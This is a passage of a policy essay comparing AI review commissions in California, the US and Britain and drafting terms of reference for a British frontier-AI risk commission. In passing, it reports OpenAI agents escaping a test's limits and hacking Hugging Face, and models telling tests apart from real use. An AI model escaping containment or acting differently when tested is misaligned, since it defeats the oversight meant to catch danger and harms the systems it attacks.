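The law is mild. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company large enough to have the main duties. The 10²⁶ threshold may also become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues themselves pointed out that developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a capable model can fall below a fixed threshold. The yearly review can recommend changing the threshold, but legislators would have to make the change.

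### The US National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to work out how the United States should develop AI for defence and national security. The same defence act set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the others. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google.

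The commission's staff wrote draft bills and executive orders to go with its proposals, as the Solarium staff did. They also sent Congress recommendations in batches during 2020, so legislators could put some of them into the next defence act before the final report came out in March 2021. That act, for example, moved the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the deputy defence secretary, which was close to what the commission had asked for.

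The final report opened with the warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Its more prominent proposals fared as follows.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion of federal money for making computer chips | Congress provided $39 billion in August 2022, plus a tax credit |
| Shared computing power and data for academic researchers | A task force published a plan in January 2023, and a pilot began a year later |
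| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 | Not adopted; a group of senators was still asking for it in May 2024 |
| A national academy to train digital staff for government | Congress had not created it two years after the report |
| A White House council on technology, led by the vice-president | The president had not created it two years after the report |
| A public commitment that only humans may authorise nuclear weapons, with China and Russia asked to match it | The United States restated the policy in 2022, and China's president agreed to the principle in November 2024 |

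These six cases are too few and too hand-picked to give an adoption rate. The record is mixed, but still respectable by Tama's standard for agenda commissions. The largest success, chip subsidies, is the hardest to credit to the commission. Legislators had already introduced the subsidies in 2020, chip makers lobbied for them, and a worldwide shortage was then more persuasive than any report could be. The commission may deserve more credit for the pledge on nuclear weapons, since few lobbyists were asking for it, but the principle was already American policy.

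The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for access to the commission's work. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that freedom-of-information law covered the commission, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings to the public. In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chair, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the shared computing scheme would send public money to the large cloud companies, several of which had people on the commission.

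This does not show that the proposals were bad. The executives knew how far the Pentagon lagged behind private companies, and a panel without them would have had less standing in Silicon Valley. But the commission's job was to find ways for the country to use AI faster, and the commissioners' companies stood to gain from nearly any answer. If the same people had been asked how to limit frontier models, their companies would have stood to lose, as the banks did from the Vickers commission.

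### Britain's healthcare commission: 44 out of 44

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator of drugs and medical devices, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, an eye consultant, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, a family doctor and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as his deputy. Its members included representatives of technology suppliers such as Google and Microsoft, according to HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025).

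The ministers had mixed purposes. The remit included patient safety, accountability and transparency, but the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) also lists among its aims making the National Health Service (NHS) the most AI-enabled health system in the world and attracting investment. The commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people. In a separate study, 78 members of the public attended workshops over two months. They put accuracy first and made human oversight a condition of their support.

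MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's advice, published on 10 September 2026. A new AI tool would first work under close supervision, like a learner driver, and would get fuller approval if it performed safely. The regulator would monitor tools throughout their use instead of approving them once, because their performance can change after hospitals start to use them. Patients could look up safety problems with a particular device, and the regulator would get stronger enforcement powers.

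On 6 October the government accepted every recommendation, as UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms. That took 26 days. By the usual measure the commission has done better than any other body in this history, but most of the work lies ahead:

- **Begun.** The MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers test AI devices under its supervision. This phase deals with monitoring devices after hospitals start using them.
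- **Promised by December 2026.** Draft guidance on how makers can change an AI device after approval.
- **Promised for 2027.** A consultation on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them, and by the spring a timetable for all 44 recommendations.

Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that ministers committed only to exploring staged approvals, one of the commission's central ideas. The government's acceptance of this recommendation therefore fell short of adopting it.

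Even the parts under way do not come entirely from the commission. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) shows that the health department had already agreed to fund AI Airlock with £1.2 million a year until 2029, and that the scheme's second phase had recommended guidance on planned changes to devices. The regulator had also appointed the commission to advise on its own rules, and its chief executive promised at the launch to act on the results, so ministers had little reason to refuse the advice.

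In March 2025 the government accepted 15 recommendations on regulating AI from the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert body that advises on new technologies, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). Six months later it announced a new commission on much the same problem. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it now needs.

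### Did these reviews avoid the hardest risks?

| | California working group | US National Security Commission on AI | UK healthcare commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to final report | 9 months | 31 months | Under 12 months |
| Members | University and think-tank scholars | Technology executives, scientists and former officials | Doctors, regulators, researchers and technology suppliers |
| Remit | Rules for generative AI, mainly frontier models | AI for defence and national security | Rules for AI in patient care |
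| Bill already in play | SB 53 | The yearly defence act | None |
| Main danger | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Falling behind China | Faulty or biased medical tools |
| Result so far | A law 15 weeks after the report | Some proposals adopted over three years | All accepted, few begun |

The healthcare commission fits the suspicion that reviews succeed when they avoid the worst dangers. A regulator for medical devices already existed, and device makers wanted clearer rules because uncertainty was delaying their products. Their trade body, ABHI, contributed to the work and welcomed the result. Companies had reason to like the exchange of earlier access to hospitals for closer monitoring. Ministers accepted all the commission's proposals, but how they handle the harsher ones, on enforcement, will be a better test of their commitment.

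California does not fit this pattern. Its law covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion of damage, including from models that escape their developers' control. But the state avoided the more burdensome remedies. In all these cases, governments moved fastest on measures that burdened powerful companies little or benefited them, such as disclosure rules, subsidies and quicker approvals. Three reviews are too few to establish a rule, and the Vickers Commission won a costly reform that the industry opposed. But Vickers followed a recent banking crisis, whereas none of these panels could cite a comparable AI disaster.

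Sector reviews are still useful. If staged approval works for diagnostic software, regulators will know more about how to apply it to general-purpose models. However, a series of sector reviews would miss dangers that don't belong to any sector. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks other computer systems is not a medical device or a financial product, so no health or banking regulator would examine it before its release.

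### What legislators' own reports achieve

British ministers have not appointed a commission on AI, but parliamentary committees have examined the subject. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with twelve members from both Houses, worked for fourteen months before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to reply but had apparently not done so by early December.

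The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. It began on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety. It then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared five weeks later. It points out that Britain has no law on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute tests models only because companies let it, and has no power to make them hand over a model before release or report an incident.

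The committee listed ten gaps. California's SB 53 has at least partly filled two of them, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The committee also wanted ministers to define which risks are acceptable, gain the power to restrict or halt a model's release, and control how companies use powerful models internally before release. These proposals go well beyond anything governments have so far acted on from the three commissions' reports.

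The government has not formally replied to the committee, but on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the day marked the start of a new conversation about AI, and set out principles on AI safety. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He wrote that the committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham picked up, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Burnham also quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. That letter could have led him to give the same speech without the committee's work.

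Legislators have some advantages over commissioners. They can question companies in public, choose their own subject and vote on any law that follows. They don't need a minister's permission to examine the hardest risks, whereas the Pensions Commission in effect did. But seven of a select committee's eleven members come from the governing party, no minister has asked for its advice, and its staff is small. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, also made up of legislators, changed the banking reform largely because a bill was already in front of it. The Commons committee has no frontier AI bill to amend, though before the 2024 election Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

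### The proposal for a US congressional commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary who also used to run the Markle Foundation, argued in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that Congress should create a bipartisan commission on AI risk. She thinks the debate about whether government must act should be over, since leaders of the main AI companies are themselves asking for regulation, but she thinks Congress is not ready to decide how to act.

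Her commission would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and companies, AI developers among them. It would have six months for a first report, so that a new Congress could legislate in the spring of 2027. She would give it four questions:

1. What should the federal government do, and which abilities does it need to build?
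2. What must developers owe the public, and what must the businesses that use their models owe, and how should government enforce it?
3. How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird wants Congress to act without waiting for the answers. She would start government safety reviews at once and place independent reviewers inside AI companies.

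The timetable is the easiest part to doubt, because a congressional commission that meant to report by spring would need members, money and staff almost immediately. The National Security Commission on AI published its interim report fifteen months after the law that created it, and Mark Montgomery of the Solarium Commission found that many panels spend at least a year on hiring and offices. A commission would also give any legislator who disliked regulation a respectable reason to vote against a bill until the commissioners had finished.

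Her precedents do not help much either. The Aspin–Brown Commission, Harold Brown's panel on the intelligence agencies, pointed the agencies towards terrorism in 1996, but it had less influence than most commissions. The 9/11 Commission followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Her best example of speed is a private task force that the Markle Foundation set up in April 2002. Within six months it produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its ideas. She was the foundation's chief executive, so she has reason to favor the example, but it suggests that a foundation could begin the work before Congress agrees on a commission's members.

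Industry capture is a more serious objection. Baird treats the companies' calls for regulation as a sign of good faith, but a large company can also favour rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. A commission has to hear what only developers know about their models, but they could testify as witnesses, as they did in Westminster, without voting on the recommendations. Legislators helped the Solarium Commission, but the committee leaders Baird wants to include would help only while AI regulation does not divide the parties.

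Members of Congress have also already drafted bills on frontier AI, including measures that would let the government block a dangerous model. That leaves less for a new commission to do, since drafting legislation was one of the Solarium Commission's main contributions. It could still settle differences between the bills, such as which risks justify blocking a release, or test whether their enforcement would work. It could do so while committees hold hearings, if its remit included those questions and Congress did not promise to wait. It would also have something to add on Baird's fourth question, because an American law cannot by itself bind developers in China.

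## Writing the terms of reference for an AI risk review

A government that wants an AI commission of the kind Baird proposed for Congress can copy a good deal from the older reviews of pensions, floods and banks, but not their timetables, because AI changes faster than any of those subjects did. The terms of reference also have to allow for private companies holding the best evidence, experts disagreeing about the size of the danger, and the limits of what one country can do.

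### Where the comparison weakens

The Pensions Commission could build its own models from available data, and the Delta Committee could consult scientists who were free to publish. AI developers, however, know about test results, accidents and unreleased models long before outsiders do. Even testers with direct access to a model learn less than they used to. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

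Disagreement about AI is also more fundamental than disagreement about pensions was. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Doubts about how many people were saving too little hardly changed the remedy for pensions, but someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent will want different laws from someone who puts it at 10 per cent.

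Britain could raise its pension age without other countries' agreement, but most of the leading AI models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out. In September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. British access depended on goodwill, and a foreign government was able to interrupt it without passing a law.

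### How far AI could move during a review

The Pensions Commission took 35 months from its appointment to its main report. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) suggests how much AI could change over a period that long. It tested AI models' research skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The study then compared how much computing time a model and the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 5 months.

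| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a 12-month review | Growth in a 35-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Fast end of the margin of error | 133-fold | 1.6 million-fold |
| 3 months | Central estimate | 16-fold (4 doublings) | About 3,250-fold (11.7 doublings) |
| 5 months | Slow end of the margin of error | 5-fold | 128-fold |
| 14.6 months | Quality of the final result, ignoring computing time | 1.8-fold | 5-fold |

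These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the three-month trend covers less than a year and nobody knows whether it will continue for three years. The tasks were small enough to run on one chip and had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none that contained a truly new idea. The last row covers the same models and tasks but shows steady growth without acceleration, so a commission could make progress look reassuring or alarming by choosing its measure.

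Trends can also change suddenly. Before December 2025 the efficiency measure doubled only every 14 months. A commission that started that autumn would reasonably have planned for a 1.8-fold rise over the following year, but the newer trend implies a 16-fold rise. A review of AI should therefore report within a year, say which measures it relies on, and be required to correct itself when they change unexpectedly.

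### Who appoints the members, and who may serve

A prime minister or president can appoint a commission fastest and is also best placed to act on its advice. In Britain, the obvious recipient of that advice is now the new cabinet committee on AI. Andy Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026, with himself as chair, according to Zhang (2026) in *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. But when a leader appoints a commission alone, opponents can dismiss it because they had no part in choosing its members.

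A party can also appoint its own panel, as House Democrats did in December 2025 (Route Fifty, *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, 2025). Such a panel can prepare the party for office, but it can't give the other party's legislators a reason to vote for its proposals.

Appointment by a legislature offers more balance, though how much depends on the division of seats and the voting rule. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would set up a commission on how AI changes jobs, education and taxes. MeriTalk (2026) reports that a matching bipartisan bill has been introduced in the House. Majority-party leaders in the two chambers would choose six of the ten voting members, and minority-party leaders four. The bill calls for "consensus legislative recommendations" but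 lets a simple majority decide. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was also divided six to four between the parties, and its members split along party lines. Equal numbers, or a rule requiring agreement from at least one member on each side, would better serve the bill's aim of consensus.

A small panel reaches agreement more easily, as the three pensions commissioners did. An AI risk review probably needs a few more members, because no one person is an expert in computer security, biology, law and public spending. Seven seems enough to cover these subjects while still letting everyone argue around one table.

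Industry members bring knowledge, but their employers have a stake in the commission's conclusions. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a public research funder, and had accepted a lobbying role with Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too large to manage by sitting out particular decisions (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Most decisions on an AI risk commission would affect the developers, so a member with such a job would have to sit out most of the work.

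The American bill bars anyone with a "personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. A strict reading might exclude anyone whose pension fund owns technology shares. A workable rule would exclude people who were recently paid by a developer or directly own shares in one, and would let the companies give evidence but not vote.

### How often to report, and how to get the evidence

A single report gives ministers and journalists a single moment to pay attention, and able people will leave other work for a few months to write it, but it starts to go out of date at once. A standing panel can keep its estimates current, but its reports may become routine, and no particular edition forces a decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a workshop of 22 experts that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update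 risk estimates. A temporary commission can start that work if a permanent body takes over its data and methods.

A commission that relies on voluntary cooperation can start questioning companies on its first day, and they may be more candid, but they can stop cooperating when the questions become awkward. The American bill would let its commission issue subpoenas if both co-chairs, one from each party, sign them. Companies could fairly object that leaked documents about dangerous AI abilities would help criminals. A commission can reduce that danger by reading the most sensitive material on secure premises and publishing only its conclusions.

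The bill would also exempt the commission's records from freedom-of-information law, which the courts applied to the National Security Commission on AI. A narrower exemption for security and trade secrets would protect sensitive documents without hiding who lobbied the members.

A British order would be hard to enforce against files in California. It would have more force if it applied to any company that sells access to its models in Britain, since a company that refused would risk losing that market. The commission could also name companies that refused, at no expense and without a foreign government's help.

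### What the reports should contain

A report limited to facts is the easiest for commissioners to agree on, but also the easiest for ministers to ignore. A list of options respects ministers' right to choose, but they can choose none of them. Ministers are expected to respond to recommendations, but making them takes experts beyond their expertise. The Pensions Commission reported the facts first and made proposals later, which is a reasonable compromise. For AI, the gap between the two reports should be months, because the facts will be out of date within a year.

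The commissioners must also decide how to describe the danger. A worst case suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to let a company release a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards, but it may be criticized as exaggerated, as the Delta Committee was. An estimate of the damage in money is easy for finance ministers to use, but almost nobody else can see the assumptions behind it. A range gives a more honest picture, provided the commission explains where it comes from.

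Jackson and colleagues found no agreed method for producing such numbers. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into component failures and multiply the probabilities, because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model. It is still possible to work through particular paths to harm. Take an invented attack on a power grid:

1. The attackers find an unknown software flaw in half of their attempts.
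2. If they find one, they enter the control system unnoticed four times in ten.
3. Once inside, they cause an outage lasting days one time in ten.

Together these give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent per attempt. If tests suggest that a new model would raise the last figure to 0.4, the estimate becomes 8 per cent. Bayesian networks, one of the two methods the workshop compared, do this updating for many linked steps at once. Their main weakness is that experts find it hard to give reliable probabilities for events they have never seen. Readers can still see which step the commissioners disagree about.

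For spending decisions, the commission can use Jones's equation to ask whether the risk is high enough to make a measure worth its cost. It does not need an exact figure for the total risk.

### After the final report

A fixed date for replying stops ministers from waiting until interest has faded, though a longer period gives departments more time to cost the proposals. British select committees expect an answer within two months, but nothing happens if ministers miss the date. The American bill gives four cabinet secretaries 60 days to assess the final report individually, so one reluctant department can't hold up the others. The remit should require a date and a responsible minister for each proposal ministers accept, because acceptance alone doesn't settle who will carry it out or when. Ministers accepted all 44 proposals on AI in healthcare and set out first steps, but left the full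 list of dates and responsibilities until spring 2027.

The American commission would close 120 days after its final report and leave no successor. Closing on time keeps a commission from looking for reasons to exist. But if a British review closed the same way, nobody would keep the work going, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The AI Security Institute has the technical skill, but it is part of government and would have to judge its own ministers' progress. A small independent committee modelled on the Climate Change Committee would be better placed to judge that progress.

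### A sample remit

The following terms are for a hypothetical British commission. They combine features that worked in different cases, but no government has tried them all together.

**Commission on Frontier AI Risk: terms of reference**

1. **Purpose.** The commission starts on 1 February 2027. It advises the government and parliament on preventing large-scale harm from frontier AI. It covers attacks on essential services, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that act outside human control, including systems that companies use internally to build new models.
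2. **Limits.** It makes no proposals on employment, copyright or military AI. It may examine these subjects where they affect a question in clause 1, and must say if this limit has prevented it from reaching a conclusion.
3. **Members.** There are seven. The prime minister chooses the chair and three others, the leader of the opposition chooses two, and the leader of the next-largest party chooses one. No member sits in parliament. No member holds shares directly in an AI developer, or has worked for one or taken money from one in the past two years.
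4. **Staff and money.** The commission has 24 staff: ten analysts, six model testers on loan from the AI Security Institute, four lawyers who draft legislation and four administrators. Departments release them by 1 March 2027. The budget is £6 million, including £1 million for the work in clause 11.
5. **Evidence.** By 15 February 2027 the government introduces a bill that lets the commission demand documents, answers and supervised tests from any company offering a frontier model in Britain. Until the bill passes, the commission asks for voluntary cooperation. It publishes a list of refusals.
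6. **Facts report, by 31 May 2027.** For each danger, the commission sets out the steps that lead to harm, the evidence for each step, and a low, middle and high estimate of the risk, or its reasons for giving none. If members disagree, it prints each member's estimate. It makes no recommendations.
7. **Proposals report, by 30 September 2027.** The commission makes no more than five main proposals. For each it names the responsible minister, estimates the cost, says who would pay and supplies draft legislation. It explains which proposals depend on its high estimates and which options it rejected.
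8. **Early updates.** Within 21 days of any of these events, the commission publishes up to ten pages saying whether its findings have changed:
   - an AI system enters computers that run an essential service without permission;
   - a developer reports that AI has designed and trained a new model with little or no human direction;
   - independent tests show that a model gives novices substantial help towards a biological or chemical weapon;
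   - the main measure of AI ability in the facts report rises twice as fast as the commission expected over three months;
   - a company or foreign government withdraws access that a finding depends on.
9. **Government's reply, by 30 November 2027.** The prime minister tells the Commons which proposals the government accepts, amends or rejects, and why, and gives a date for carrying out each one it accepts. The government provides time for a debate within 30 days.
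10. **Other work.** No department may postpone a bill, a rule or enforcement because the commission is sitting.
11. **Successor.** The commission closes on 31 January 2028. An independent committee of five, which parliament establishes by law, takes over its evidence, updates the facts every six months and reports yearly on the government's progress. Until that law passes, three of the commissioners do this work part-time.

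Eight months is a tight timetable, but on the three-month trend AI research efficiency would still rise sixfold in that time, and about two and a half times between the two reports. Clause 8 is therefore as important as either deadline. Its trigger for unauthorised access deliberately sets a high bar, because the staff might otherwise spend the year writing updates on incidents like the one in July 2026, described in Onwurah's letter, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. The trigger about AI building new models reflects Burnham's stated worry that humans may soon play little part in AI research and could lose control of it.

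Clause 5 is the weakest point. Parliament may not pass the bill before the facts report is due, and that report would then rest on whatever companies chose to share. The next general election must be held by August 2029, about twenty months after the reply would come, so ministers would have time to legislate if they started promptly.

### What changes for an international panel

An international panel can't demand company documents unless countries agree a treaty giving it that power. Without one, it would have to rely on national testing bodies that agree to pool their results, and it should say which countries took part. It would also need members from every region. A strict ban on industry ties would be harder to apply because a few companies employ so many of the specialists. Governments may be able to agree only to publish each member's interests and limit each employer to one seat.

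The panel could still answer precise questions without recommending a law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Governments could ask a panel which models each limit would cover, how easily developers could evade it and how soon better training methods would make it obsolete. One proposal would have governments revisit the limit every year, and two other researchers suggested doing so every couple of months.

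The terms of reference should schedule the review around an international negotiation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is already collecting evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. A panel could deliver its answers before governments meet, and each government could reply in public at the meeting. Nobody could force a government to reply, but the public would see which ones had not. Only the co-chairs should have to approve early updates, because a text that needed every government's approval would arrive too late.

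### Signs that a review is failing

Most failing commissions give some warning before they report. The limits in this table are judgements, chosen to fit the sample timetable.

| Sign | How to spot it early | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slow start | Fewer than half the staff are at work by 1 March | The prime minister orders departments to release people |
| Companies stall | After 30 days, developers have left a quarter of requests unanswered | Use legal powers, and publish the names |
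| Ministers hide behind the review | They cite it in parliament as a reason to delay a bill | The chair objects publicly and cites clause 10 |
| Members divide by party | A trial vote in April splits them according to who chose them | Print the competing estimates, and narrow the question |
| Nobody will champion the result | By June no senior minister or opposition spokesperson has discussed next steps with the chair | Seek sponsors before drafting the proposals |
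| The facts are stale | The draft relies mainly on models that companies have since replaced | Delay by weeks to retest, or mark the affected findings |
| The proposals are vague | A July draft lacks a cost or a responsible minister | Finish the proposal or drop it |

Industry criticism does not belong on the list, since the Vickers Commission attracted plenty and still changed the law. Early unanimity is not always a good sign, because members can agree quickly on wording that commits nobody to anything. An outsider reading a draft should check what it would require a minister to do differently.

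### Would a review delay rules that are needed now?

Opponents of regulation have used calls for evidence to delay it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the examples of tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985, when such calls helped protect the industries. AI developers could gain even more from a delay, because several generations of models appear in eight months.

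Casper and colleagues don't conclude that governments should ignore evidence. They argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce it, and list fifteen goals that would help. They found substantial room for such measures in Britain, the United States, China, the EU and three other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, likewise asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence. These rules don't have to wait for a review, and would make it better:

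- **Incident reports.** Developers tell the government about serious accidents and escapes. California already requires such reports from frontier developers, so sending them to London as well would add little work.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Employees could then speak to the commission without risking their jobs.
- **Access before release.** A law would replace the voluntary arrangement that lets the AI Security Institute test new models.
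- **Published safety plans.** Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, mostly without any legal duty. A law would stop them from quietly withdrawing the plans.
- **A temporary power to stop a release.** Ministers could block a model for a limited period on the institute's advice, and the power would lapse after eighteen months unless parliament renewed it.

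The temporary power is the most contentious of these measures, because ministers could misuse it and a mistaken block could cost a company a great deal. It is also the only one that could stop a disaster while the commission is still working. Its expiry date limits the damage if parliament has judged badly.

Other decisions are better left to the commission, including what level of risk should require a licence, who pays when a model causes harm, and whether Britain needs a new regulator. Companies would base investments on the answers, so mistakes would be expensive to reverse, and rival parties need time to agree on rules that each would keep when in government.

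Pursuing the commission and the reporting bill at the same time has drawbacks. Parliament's time is limited, and modest reporting rules might weaken support for stronger ones. A government could also announce the commission and then neglect the bill. The safest order is to introduce the bill before naming the commissioners. If ministers won't do that, legislators have good reason to suspect that the review is a way to avoid deciding, and should put their effort into the bill.
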